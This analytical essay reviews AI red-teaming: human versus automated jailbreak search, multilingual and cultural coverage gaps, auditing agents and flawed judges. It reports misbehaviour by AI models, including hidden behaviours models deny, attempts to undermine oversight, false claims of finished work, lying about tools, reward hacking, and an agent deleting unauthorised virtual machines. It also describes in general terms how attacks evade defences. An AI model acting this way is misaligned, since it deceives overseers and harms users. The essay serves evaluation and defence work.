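Four private red-teaming firms started work on 3 June, and OpenAI published its system card on 9 July. OpenAI reports that it mitigated all of the firms' findings before launch. For the institute's findings, it says only that by launch it had worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks reported. The institute expected further testing to find similar ones. Every round of the institute's testing before release had found a universal jailbreak.

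The contrast between the search and the experts shows that a very large automated search can miss universal jailbreaks that skilled people can find. The 700,000 hours are therefore a measure of effort and little evidence of how many weaknesses remained.

This result doesn't prove that people are better attackers than machines. The automated search found a jailbreak that partly worked, and OpenAI fixed it, which presumably made the experts' job harder. The experts may also have used their own programs. To settle which side is better, OpenAI would have to let both attack the same version of the system with the same information, then compare what each finds.

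### The results for Astra

In Astra's testing two months later, by contrast, OpenAI's automated searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and the company added safeguards against them. Four private firms, which combine expert testers with automated methods, found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria.

The two results use different standards, however. The firms' jailbreaks had to get help that the policy forbids while preserving the model's ability to do the work, which OpenAI checked on an exploit-writing benchmark. OpenAI says only that the jailbreaks from its own search "elicited exploit-development assistance", which may be a lower bar. Access also differed, since much of the internal testing could use Astra's private reasoning and the internal policies behind the safeguards, while the firms got feedback on which stage of the safeguards had blocked them.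 The card's section on safeguards includes no jailbreak results from the UK institute, whose experts had been the ones to break GPT-5.6 each time.

OpenAI puts one measured part of the automated work on Astra at about 200,000 GPU-hours. That figure counts only the computing used by the target model, not by the attackers, so the drop from the previous model's 700,000 may be smaller than it appears. OpenAI also says that its newer attackers, including GPT-Red, get more out of the same computing time. Outsiders can therefore learn very little from GPU-hours about how thorough a search was, even when the same company reports them for two consecutive models.

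The automated work on Astra also included replaying old jailbreaks and systematically varying them, but only the search for new methods produced successful exploits on the benchmark. This fits the pattern in the earlier experiments, where developers could block known attacks and close variants quite well, and the attacks that still succeeded were of other kinds.

There is good evidence that the model itself also became harder to jailbreak. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra, without the classifiers, refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacker models had written those prompts to break earlier GPT models, so the comparison was bound to favor Astra. To check that Astra hadn't just learned to resist familiar attackers, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training. Astra still failed to refuse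 about one prompt in twelve.

### The price of a jailbreak

GPU-hours, attempts and expert hours are hard to compare. FAR.AI's leaderboard measures effort as the estimated monetary cost of finding one universal jailbreak with its toolkit of known techniques.

FAR.AI found a jailbreak for Grok 4.5 at a cost of $58. It found none for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5, for which the cost was more than $14,000. Hundreds of different jailbreaks worked on the two weakest models, and some were made from parts that anyone could find on public forums in about fifteen minutes.

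If a model never breaks during testing, a price of this kind can only be a lower limit. Suppose a tester spends $30,000 on randomly chosen attacks and none of them is universal. By the rule of three, an attacker choosing attacks in the same way would, with 95% confidence, have to spend at least $10,000 on average to find a universal one. The limit rises with the tester's budget, so a higher figure can reflect a stronger model or a longer test.

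It also applies only to an attacker who uses that toolkit. At an assumed $300 an hour, two working days of an expert's time cost $4,800, about a third of FAR.AI's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK experts often needed less time than that to break the same model. They had privileged access and attacked pre-release versions, so their cost isn't what a member of the public would pay either. But it shows that recombining known techniques isn't necessarily the cheapest way to find a jailbreak.

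FAR.AI says its headline figures assume an attacker who puts in little effort. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold for some models. FAR.AI also held some attacks back. It says the dollar figures measure how hard a jailbreak is to find, not what anyone would pay for one.

The measure is most useful at the bottom of the ranking, where a price of $58 shows that almost anyone could afford to break the model, regardless of what an expert could do. At the top, it shows that two developers have blocked the cheap combinations of known methods. That is a real achievement, and it is the part of the job that automated testing does best.

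### People and programs working together

Most serious red-teaming now combines human and automated attacks, so treating them as competitors is partly artificial. The outside firms that work with OpenAI use both, and people design every automated search, decide what counts as success and choose when to stop.

The only sizeable data here on combining manual and automated work come from Crucible. Mulla and colleagues recommend that people come up with promising ideas and let programs test the variations, but their results are a little at odds with this advice. Users who combined manual and automated sessions on a challenge solved it 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for those who only used automation. This difference is probably due more to the users than to the method. Many people must have turned to a program after failing by hand, so the mixed group would include more of the cases that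 had already proved difficult. Both groups did better than users who worked only by hand.

Nasr and colleagues give a clearer example of what a person can add. One of the defences they tested, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a harmless dummy request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent still takes the same actions. Against a version built on Meta's Llama 3.3, the search program succeeded 76% of the time without a description of the defence. When the researchers gave it a full description, it quickly found a way to make the agent behave differently in the two runs, and succeeded 95% of the time. The program did all the searching in both cases. People contributed knowledge of the target, which is also the main thing OpenAI gave the UK experts.

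A developer can therefore get more from an automated attacker by giving it everything the staff know about the safeguards, and can make better use of its experts by having programs try variations on each of their ideas. A trial would properly measure how much an attacker model helps experts if the same people attacked the same targets with and without it, in random order.

The table sets out the direct comparisons, with Astra's two testing programmes added.

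| Source | Task | Access | Budget | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mulla and colleagues | 30 challenges, mostly extracting secrets | The same for everyone | On average 8 attempts by hand, 473 with automation | Automation, 69.5% to 47.6%; manual work per attempt |
| Nasr and colleagues | 29 prompt injection scenarios | The search saw filter scores; people didn't know about the defences | One run of up to 800 queries; several hundred people | People together, 100% to 69%; the best individual, 75% |
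| OpenAI, GPT-Red | Prompt injection on GPT-5.1, in a replica of a contest | GPT-Red had trained on related models; the contest hid model names | About 510 human attempts per model and scenario in the original contest | GPT-Red, 84% to 13% |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 | Universal jailbreaks for hacking | UK experts saw the monitor's reasoning, the policy and classifier labels | 700,000 GPU-hours; often hours per expert jailbreak | UK experts, who succeeded in every round |
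| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Jailbreaks for hacking | Internal search saw the model's reasoning and policies; firms saw blocking decisions | Over 200,000 GPU-hours; four firms | Automated search, though by a possibly lower standard |

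## Harms the automated search does not look for or recognise

The comparisons between people and machines all used a goal chosen in advance, such as extracting a secret or getting an agent to leak data. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, accepts that automation usually wins such contests but argues that the results can't show whether it could replace human testers. A program can search a list of harms more thoroughly than people do and still not detect that a harm is missing from the list.

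He calls the missing part the **threat-model coverage gap**, meaning the difference between the population a threat model was written for and the population that uses the system.

### The argument from cryptography and medicine

For about two decades, academic cryptographers judged a system by its mathematics. In 1993 Ross Anderson surveyed fraud against cash machines and found that almost all of it came from faulty implementation, deployment mistakes and exploited bank procedures, not from attacks on the mathematics. Researchers with other backgrounds later showed that they could recover a secret key by timing a device's calculations or measuring the current it drew. According to Gaikwad, working harder on the mathematics would never have led to these attacks.

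His other precedent is medicine. From 1977 to 1993, the US drug regulator kept women who could become pregnant out of most early trials, so doctors had data mostly on men. Manufacturers of pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood through the skin, calibrated them mostly on light-skinned people. A 2020 study found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients.

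In both fields, the tests were sound for the cases they covered but did not reveal problems in others. Gaikwad thinks red-teaming benchmarks have the same flaw because they are mostly written in English, with American and British law in mind.

The precedents show that experts can overlook a whole class of failure for decades, and that outsiders often find it. They are weaker evidence about what a program can do. A cryptanalysis program of the 1990s contained nothing about electric current, while a language model has trained on text about electronics, Ugandan school exams and many other subjects its developers know little about. Whether it uses that knowledge without being told to has to be tested.

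Gaikwad accepts that developers can repair some failures after release, but argues that faster repairs don't help with failures nobody reports. Incident databases draw mostly on English-language news, so a harm may never enter them if its victims can't interest an English-speaking reporter. His argument is weaker for a developer that looks for new misbehaviour in its own traffic, which doesn't depend on victims' reports.

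He proposes scoring search efficiency and threat-model expansion separately. Search efficiency is how well a tester finds failures within a stated threat model. Threat-model expansion is how quickly a tester brings up kinds of harm that nobody had catalogued. OpenAI's GPT-Red would score very well on search efficiency. Its discovery of fake chain-of-thought attacks would not count towards threat-model expansion, because they were a new way to reach goals that OpenAI had already set. Wallace and colleagues say that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red missed.

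A tester could raise the second score just by splitting old categories into finer ones. Zhang and colleagues, for example, derived 2,255 risks from eight categories. People would therefore still have to decide which additions matter. Gaikwad makes a related request that is easier to meet, which is that anyone who releases a benchmark should state which languages, legal systems and settings it leaves out.

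### A small test in six languages

Gaikwad also ran an experiment designed to take about two hours on a laptop. He machine-translated 100 requests from HarmBench, a public English benchmark, into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. He sent all six versions to Llama-3.1-8B and used a small safety classifier, Llama Guard 3 1B, to judge the answers. He left out 25 copyright requests because the model could reproduce English song lyrics but couldn't write fluent Yoruba ones, so those requests measured its ability instead of its safety.

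None of the 75 remaining English requests drew an unsafe answer. The 375 requests in other languages drew 35 unsafe answers (9.3%), with between five and eight in each language. If the true rates were equal, a difference this large would occur by chance about once in 770 tests.

That calculation treats the 375 requests as independent, but they are the same 75 requests in five languages, so the 35 failures could come from as few as ten distinct requests. A bigger worry is that nobody who speaks the languages checked the judge's verdicts. If the judge wrongly flagged 9% of non-English answers, a perfectly safe model would have produced the same result. The machine translation may also have made some requests vaguer or odder than the originals, and the only target was one small open model from 2024.

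Even if the result is right, it concerns only part of Gaikwad's argument. The requests came from an English list, so the test shows that a known harm can get through in another language, but it can't reveal harms missing from the list. Translation is also easy to automate, as his own program shows.

### Changing the language

Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*, ran a much larger test at Amazon. Their method, MM-ART, starts with a few opening messages written by people. A language model writes more opening messages in English, then continues each conversation for five turns, adapting to the replies. A translation program translates each message into the target language and each reply back into English, and a judge grades the English version.

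Gaikwad cites the headline result that models had up to 195% more safety failures in non-English conversations. That figure compares Japanese conversations after five turns with English ones after one. The table separates the change in language from the change in number of turns, using averages over four models from 2024.

| Language | Unsafe first answer | Unsafe answer within five turns |
|---|---|---|
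| English | 21% | 36% |
| Japanese | 34% | 62% |

Conversations in Japanese produced 62% to 72% more failures than English conversations of the same length. The effects of language and length roughly multiply.

MM-ART is itself an automated attacker. People chose the seven languages and seven categories of harm, and the program needed very little help after that. Its results support Gaikwad's view that tests in English miss a good deal, but they also show that a program can close a gap with little human effort once somebody has identified it. The 117 opening messages that people wrote varied more than the machine-written ones, and Singhania and colleagues note that the machine's prompts stayed tied to the human examples.

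### Changing the setting

Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TukaBench*, tested the effects of language and culture separately. They took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, another public English benchmark, and had people correct machine translations of them into seven African languages. They also adapted the requests to African settings, with local names and institutions. Writers in Nigeria then composed 343 new requests without looking at the benchmark. All three sets also exist in English, so the effect of the setting can be seen without translation.

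| Model | Original requests | Adapted to African settings | New requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1% | 7% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 11% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1% | 8% | 19% |
| Grok 4.3 | 10% | 20% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-3.2 | 0% | 12% | 22% |

These are the shares of English requests that got a harmful answer. All five models gave harmful answers more often when the setting changed, although the language and the broad categories of harm stayed the same.

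The new requests overstate the difference, because the researchers had removed those that GPT-5.2 easily refused. The adapted ones didn't go through that filter, but adaptation may have made some of them milder. One original asks for a guide to cheating in online exams. Its African counterpart asks what tactics schools use to cheat in Uganda's national exams, which a journalist might also want to know. JailbreakBench is public, so developers may also have trained their models to refuse its exact wording.

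With those reservations, this is better evidence for a coverage gap than Gaikwad's own test. It also suggests that much of the gap is within categories already on the list, which included exam cheating but not the form it takes in Uganda. A developer could have a complete set of categories and still have very few of the requests that people in a given country would send.

A count of successful attacks would miss most of the effect of language alone. On average, models gave harmful answers to 15.8% of the requests in English and 17.2% in the African languages, but refusals fell from 78.1% to 62.7%. Most of that drop was matched by a rise in off-target answers, from 6.1% to 20.1%, in which the model had apparently not understood the request.

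A model that misunderstands a harmful request may give a harmful answer once it learns the language better. On the new requests in Amharic, the share of off-target answers fell from about 50% with Grok 3 to 27% with Grok 4.3, while the share of harmful answers rose from 13% to 18%. A developer that tests only for harmful answers could mistake a model's poor Amharic for good safety training, then find the failures in a later model that understands more.

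### Who writes the tests, and who judges them

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) started with material from 155 experts in six African countries, including health workers, teachers, lawyers and religious leaders. These experts had written 8,091 questions about sensitive subjects for an earlier project led by Google. One question is about a belief among young Nigerian smokers that their age protects them from the health risks. Most lists of harms include "health misinformation", but a tester in California would be unlikely to think of this example.

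Abdullahi and colleagues had language models turn some of the questions into rules of conduct for a chatbot, and into conversations that followed or broke those rules. They then tested whether safeguard classifiers and general models could identify the conversations that broke the rules. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of violations caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The best large model, DeepSeek-3.1, scored 98 in English and 81 when both the rules and the conversation were in an African language. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss-safeguard model fell from 95 to 52.

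The study tested classifiers, not chat models, so it shows a weakness in recognising violations. It doesn't compare the experts' questions with what an attacker model would have written. Language models wrote the conversations, and a program translated them. One native speaker checked 20 examples in each of only four languages, so some of the drop may come from bad translation.

*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) divided the work between people and a language model in a way that other developers could copy. Two experts on AI governance in Africa helped widen the usual list of harms. The model, Grok 3, then wrote local scenarios in bulk, each for a given country and category of harm, and three native speakers judged whether they were plausible and authentic.

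*STAR*, a Google DeepMind study, gives mixed support to the claim that testers catch the failures their own background prepares them to expect, though Gaikwad also cites it as evidence for that claim. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) recruited 225 red-teamers with varied backgrounds and gave them specific instructions, such as a rule to break and a demographic group to target. Half of the attacks on a group came from its own members, whose attacks were not significantly more successful than other people's.

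Background did affect judging. Members of the targeted group said the model had broken a rule in 45% of cases, compared with 39% for other annotators, according to the paper's table (its text gives 30%). The difference was clearest for hate speech. The study therefore supports choosing judges who have first-hand knowledge of the harm, but gives little support for requiring attackers to have the same background.

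STAR's comparison with real use is more worrying for red-teaming in general, because it shows that human testers also leave large areas untouched, even when there are hundreds of them. Weidinger and colleagues took conversations from their own study, Anthropic's 2022 crowdworkers and the DEF CON contest, added real conversations in which users had flagged something undesirable, and sorted them all into 20 groups by subject. Two groups, one on advice and one on image analysis or software, contained 44% of the flagged conversations but less than 1% of those from the three red-teaming efforts. The comparison is imperfect, because some of the flagged answers were presumably just unhelpful, and users could upload files, which STAR's testers couldn't.

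### The instructions behind an automated search

People often give an automated attacker its list of harms through its instructions. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, then tested how much the wording of instructions matters. They adapted five sets of real instructions to three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. The same attacker model used all 45 versions to make 22,500 attacks on five open models.

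Very broad instructions ("physical harm") and very specific ones (a particular poison) both led to successful attacks more often than those in between. Examples of harm were associated with higher success rates, and explicit definitions of harm with lower ones. Feffer and colleagues conclude that instructions limit which harms an exercise can reveal. This is plausible, but their experiment measured how often attacks succeeded, not how many different harms each set of instructions uncovered.

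### Auditing agents that work without a list

The obvious reply to Gaikwad is to have a language model write the list. Beutel and colleagues used one to propose thousands of attack goals. An auditing agent goes further by choosing what to try, talking to the target model, following up anything odd and reporting what it found.

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Marks, trentbrick and colleagues, 2025) describes three such agents, built at Anthropic. One explores broadly for concerning behaviour. When researchers deliberately trained quirks into models to test it, it found seven of ten. In Claude Opus 4, it also found what Anthropic calls the "spiritual bliss" state. When two copies of the model talk to each other for long enough, they very often begin expressing spiritual bliss. Anyone listing harms in advance would be unlikely to include this, so an agent can find at least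 some things it was not told to look for.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested the idea on a larger scale. They trained 56 versions of an open model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. They also trained the models not to admit the behaviour when asked. They told an investigator agent based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 that there was a hidden behaviour, but not what it was. The agent could make ten guesses after its investigation.

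With ordinary chat, the agent made at least one correct guess in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another language model to write many varied prompts, then ran them and returned the results to the agent. Most of the gain came from models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The tool helped much less on models that had learned from example conversations, which were harder to audit.

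The investigator did slightly worse, at 30.9%, when it could also read the results of Petri, an open-source auditing tool from Anthropic. Petri works from seed instructions, which are short descriptions of situations to try, and its default seeds focus on high-stakes opportunities for sabotage. With Petri's results, the number of runs (out of 64) in which the investigator identified a habit of deferring to users rose from 17 to 41, but the number in which it identified a hidden concern for animal welfare fell from 60 to 37. The choice of seeds presumably explains much of this pattern, which is a milder form of Gaikwad's problem.

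Petri's launch post, *Petri an open source auditing tool to accelerate AI safety*, reports that 111 seeds were enough to elicit deception, attempts to undermine oversight and other misbehaviour across 14 leading models. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 more seeds. *AlphaPetri automating LLM safety testing with AlphaEvolve* describes a small pilot in which seeds evolved by a program matched human-written ones, but this does not mean that the evolved seeds cover what the human-written ones leave out.

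Telling the auditing agent more about what to look for can greatly affect its results. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, used Petri to look for reward hacking, in which a coding agent gets round an impossible task with an unintended workaround. They gave the auditor records of how the target had behaved on a related benchmark. In one pairing of auditor and target, the average score for reward hacking rose from 1.7 to 6.1 on a scale of 1 to 10. But the benchmark's abstract alone, a paragraph describing the problem, produced most of the increase.

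The effect disappeared when the researchers framed the same behaviour differently. In another pairing, giving the auditor a real codebase for inspiration, meant to make the tests more realistic, lowered the average score from 4.8 to 1.3. Each average came from about 20 audits. A single clean audit of this kind is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't have the behaviour.

These agents disprove the simplest version of Gaikwad's claim, that automation can't get beyond a list, but they don't yet answer the more specific version about local knowledge. Flattery and endless talk of bliss look strange to almost anyone, but an insult that works through a local euphemism might look like an ordinary sentence to the agent, which would then have no reason to follow it up. Gaikwad says his argument would fail if an automated attacker given only an English-centred list found such harms as often as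 local evaluators did. AuditBench's method could test this by using hidden behaviours that only people from a particular country would recognise as harmful.

For now, auditing agents seem most useful alongside a person. In one Anthropic experiment, a human auditor working with an agent correctly distinguished three sabotaging models from two harmless ones, though the sabotaging models did not try to hide.

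### A million answers and ten failures

An attacker model can also find a failure that the judge doesn't recognise, or report thousands of failures that didn't happen. False reports become a serious problem when real failures are rare.

Suppose a developer collects a million answers and ten of them are real failures. The judge catches all ten, but also flags 1% of the harmless answers, or about 10,000 false alarms. Only about one flagged answer in a thousand is a real failure. If a person needs a minute to read each flagged answer, reading them all takes about 167 hours, or four working weeks.

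The measured failure rate would be just over 1%, about a thousand times the true rate. A developer can correct for this if it knows the judge's error rates. Let m be the share of answers flagged, f the share of harmless answers wrongly flagged and s the share of real failures caught. The true failure rate is then

(m − f) / (s − f)

To correct for the judge's mistakes, the developer has to know f, the share of harmless answers it wrongly flags, very precisely. If the developer believes f is 1% and it is really 1.1%, the corrected estimate is too high by about 1,000 failures per million answers, when the true rate is only ten per million. For half of the flagged answers to be real failures, the judge could wrongly flag no more than one harmless answer in 100,000.

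A second judge with the same 1% false-alarm rate would cut the 10,000 false alarms to 100 if its mistakes were unrelated to the first judge's. But most of the false alarms would remain if both judges wrongly flagged the same answers, such as refusals that mention weapons.

The problem is smaller where a program can check the outcome, as in Crucible's challenges and many prompt injection tests. This is one reason automated attacks do so well there. But someone has to write down beforehand what counts as a failure, so these tests also have the most rigid lists of failures.

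### How often judges are wrong

In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested eight judges from published red-teaming papers on the same answers. One researcher labelled 1,040 answers from two older Llama models under attack and counted 48 as real successes. The table shows four of the judges, and its last column applies each one's false-alarm rate to a million harmless answers.

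| Judge | Successes missed, of 48 | False alarms, of 992 | False alarms per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 27,000 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 20,000 |
| HarmBench's classifier | 21 | 6 | 6,000 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 35 | 45 | 45,000 |

So a 1% false-alarm rate is realistic for judges that researchers use. The last column is probably too pessimistic for ordinary traffic, because every answer here responded to a harmful request and many look suspicious even when they are refusals. The best of the eight, GPT-4o with written criteria and a yes-or-no question, had an agreement of 0.81 with the human labels, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A current model would presumably do better. All these figures depend on one person's labels.

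The choice of judge could reverse a comparison. Llama 2 appeared easier to attack than Llama 3 according to HarmBench's classifier, but harder according to OpenAI's tool. The human labels showed hardly any difference between the two models.

Judges disagree partly about what harm means. When Llama 3 answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates, two judges flagged it for violence and two treated it as parody. Wan and colleagues found that only five of the 76 papers they reviewed had developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left it to the judge.

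A judge can also have gaps. OpenAI's moderation tool has no category for misinformation, and 23 of its 35 misses were answers to requests for misinformation. With a judge like this, a developer could add misinformation to the attacker's goals and still record almost no failures.

The reliability of automated judges also varies by language. Akinode and colleagues had three native speakers label answers as harmful, refused or off-target, and compared the majority label with GPT-4.1's. The labels matched 80% of the time in Swahili but only 57% in Amharic. Newer judges, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Opus 5, averaged just under 70% across six languages, compared with 65% for GPT-4.1. Judges are therefore least reliable in some of the same languages where the lists of harms are least complete.

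Other recent studies found similar problems with judges. The three judges in Slater and colleagues' Petri experiments agreed only moderately, at 0.63 to 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. When Singhania and colleagues replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Llama Guard 3 as the judge, the failure rates they measured fell by a factor of four to five. They reviewed examples by hand and concluded that Llama Guard was missing many real failures.

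Human judgement isn't a perfect standard either. Agreement among STAR's annotators on whether a model had broken a rule was only 0.47 on a similar scale. Some disagreed, for example, about whether a fictional story containing a stereotype broke a rule.

### When the attacker learns the judge's mistakes

A fixed set of tests triggers a judge's mistakes only by chance, but an attacker trained by reinforcement learning is likely to learn to trigger them, because a false alarm earns the same reward as a real failure.

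OpenAI's moderation tool looks only at the answer. It flagged 34 harmless Llama 3 answers, 32 of which were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. An automated attacker rewarded by such a judge could score well by asking directly about bombs and getting a refusal.

Suppose an attacker starts by writing two kinds of attack equally often. The first disguises the request and gets a harmful answer 2% of the time, which the judge recognises as harmful. The second asks bluntly, and the model always refuses, but the judge mistakes the refusal for a harmful answer 30% of the time. With a drift penalty of 0.1 and the reward rule used earlier for mode collapse, training would lead to the following mix.

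| Invented example | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt requests | 50% | 94% |
| Clever disguises | 50% | 6% |
| Success rate according to the judge | 16% | 28% |
| Real success rate | 1% | 0.1% |

The attacker appears to have nearly doubled its success rate while finding real failures about one-ninth as often. A developer that trained its model on these "successes" would teach it to avoid good refusals.

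Failures that the judge misses also distort the search. If the judge gives no reward for misinformation, the attacker stops writing prompts that elicit it, even if those prompts were working. Someone reading the flagged answers would soon notice thousands of refusals among them, but wouldn't see the prompts that the attacker had stopped writing.

Developers can screen out attacks that exploit a known loophole in the grading, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red. They can also grade the final attacks with a different judge from the one used in training. If the first judge flags 28% of the answers and the second flags almost none, the attacker has probably learned to exploit the first one's mistakes. People should also read a sample of the unflagged answers, including some from early in training, when the attacker was still trying attacks that the judge didn't reward.

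## Evidence from real conversations

A company with a popular chat model can test its next model by replaying what people asked the last one, instead of guessing what they will ask. This avoids much of the mismatch that the STAR study found between the subjects red-teamers choose and those that cause trouble in real use. OpenAI has built a test of this kind, which it calls deployment simulation.

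### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI forecasts how often a new model will misbehave. OpenAI takes a random sample of user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations and removes everything after each sampled message. The new model then writes the next answer. An automated audit searches these answers for kinds of misbehaviour not yet on OpenAI's list. OpenAI adds any important ones and finalises the grading instructions for every category. The share of answers that the grader flags is the forecast. After release, the same grader reads real conversations with the new model, and OpenAI compares the two rates.

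Suppose someone spent four messages planning a holiday budget with GPT-5.2 and then asked for an exchange rate. GPT-5.4 would receive the whole conversation, including GPT-5.2's replies, and answer the last question. The user never sees that answer, so the simulation can't show what they would have said next. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates.

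The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, held between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 categories. Eleven cover harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging emotional dependence, and most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

Real conversations also make it harder for the model to detect that it is being tested. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, it labelled as tests 5.4% of the real conversations, 5.1% of the simulated ones, and at least 98.9% of conventional evaluations. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, conventional evaluations will make it look safer than it is.

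### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, a test set that OpenAI builds from real prompts on which earlier models did badly. The two methods share nine categories. Across three releases, the real failure rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%).

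Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concern extremism. No model failed any of those prompts, so the test predicted no change each time. Without extremism, the simulation gets 9 out of 10 right and Challenging Prompts gets 7, a much smaller lead. Most of the 13 cases come from releases that the researchers analysed afterwards. On GPT-5.4, the only release with forecasts fixed before anyone on the team saw the results, the simulation got all four large changes right and Challenging Prompts got two right.

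Predicting the rate itself is harder. The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 answers.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
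| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic and behaves as if it had searched for something. OpenAI's forecast of how often this would happen was too low by a factor of 21. If GPT-5.4 had answered all of ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily messages, OpenAI would have expected about 40,000 cases a day but seen 880,000. This behaviour is fairly harmless, but an error of that size in a more serious category could change a decision about release.

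OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5 times across the releases, with the largest errors roughly ten times as big.

A developer could also just assume that the new model will fail as often as the old one. This takes no extra work, and the simulation didn't clearly beat it. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but slightly worse on the average score that the researchers had chosen in advance (p = 0.66). That score penalises a forecast more heavily the less likely it made the observed number of failures, so common behaviours count for more. Three categories determined the result, and the other 17 together made very little difference. The simulation's success on lying about tools almost offset its failure on fabricated facts, which left calculator hacking to decide the outcome.

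Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation was closer than an assumption of no change in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But the assumption is bound to be wrong by at least that factor in those categories, and nobody knows before release which ones they will be. In the nine categories that changed less, the simulation was closer in only three. I'd still want the simulation, because a developer who assumes no change will never be warned of one.

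OpenAI registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before the team had looked at the outcomes. Later the researchers found two errors in the figures they were comparing against. Both corrections made the simulation look worse, and the researchers reported the corrected results.

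To find out where the forecasts went wrong, the researchers also simulated GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. Since the users' messages came from the same traffic, any gap between simulated and real rates had to come from the simulation. This gap accounted for most of the largest errors. The researchers suspect it was mainly caused by a difference between their software and the software that serves ChatGPT, which they say they have since fixed. With a perfect copy of the live system, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

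So the messages people send changed less between these models than one might fear. But all four models belong to one family, and a new feature could change what people ask for much more abruptly. For the typical category, failure rates also varied more from week to week while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, perhaps partly because OpenAI kept updating the system prompt. Even a perfect forecast of a model's average rate could therefore be far from the actual rate in a given week.

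### The forecasts for GPT-5.6

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 puts the method to use. It replays conversations with GPT-5.5 and forecasts that GPT-5.6 Sol will produce about as much forbidden content overall. Harassment, for example, should appear in 8.6 of every 100,000 answers. Two changes in forbidden content stood out from the noise:

- forbidden sexual content, up about 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers
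- harmful answers about mental health, down about 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02%

The card also forecasts about 30% fewer false claims of completed work. The simulation produced no calculator hacking, and the audit found no new kinds of misbehaviour.

OpenAI calls the rate of sexual content low. It is low as a percentage, but at 2.5 billion messages a day it would mean 1.75 million such answers instead of 1.25 million, before any other safeguard acted on them. Some of the reported changes may also be noise, because OpenAI counted a change as significant if it had less than a 10% chance of arising by accident, and did not adjust for testing many categories at once.

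By July OpenAI was comparing one simulation with another, so errors common to both should largely cancel. When it simulated GPT-5.5 on that model's own traffic, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. But it couldn't fairly check its earlier GPT-5.5 forecasts against real use, because it had changed the simulation too much since making them. This matters because forecasts are valuable mainly for being open to public disproof. OpenAI says it will prioritise such checks in future.

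### Simulating agents

Agents are harder to replay because a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and the files and websites it used may have changed since. Giving an unreleased model access to the real files and websites could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

OpenAI therefore has a second language model imitate the tools. This model can consult the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services. Williams and colleagues tested this on sessions from about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI's own staff. They showed a judge a real session and a simulated one and asked which was real. Without the extra material, the judge mistook the simulation for the real session 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the judge did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

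The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take more actions than GPT-5.5 that a user would strongly object to. Monitoring of real use inside the company showed an increase of similar size, which is a useful check on the method. In one real case, a user had authorised the deletion of three virtual machines. The model couldn't find them, so it picked three others, stopped what was running on them and deleted working files. No attacker was involved, so a red team looking for malicious users would have had no reason to test for this.

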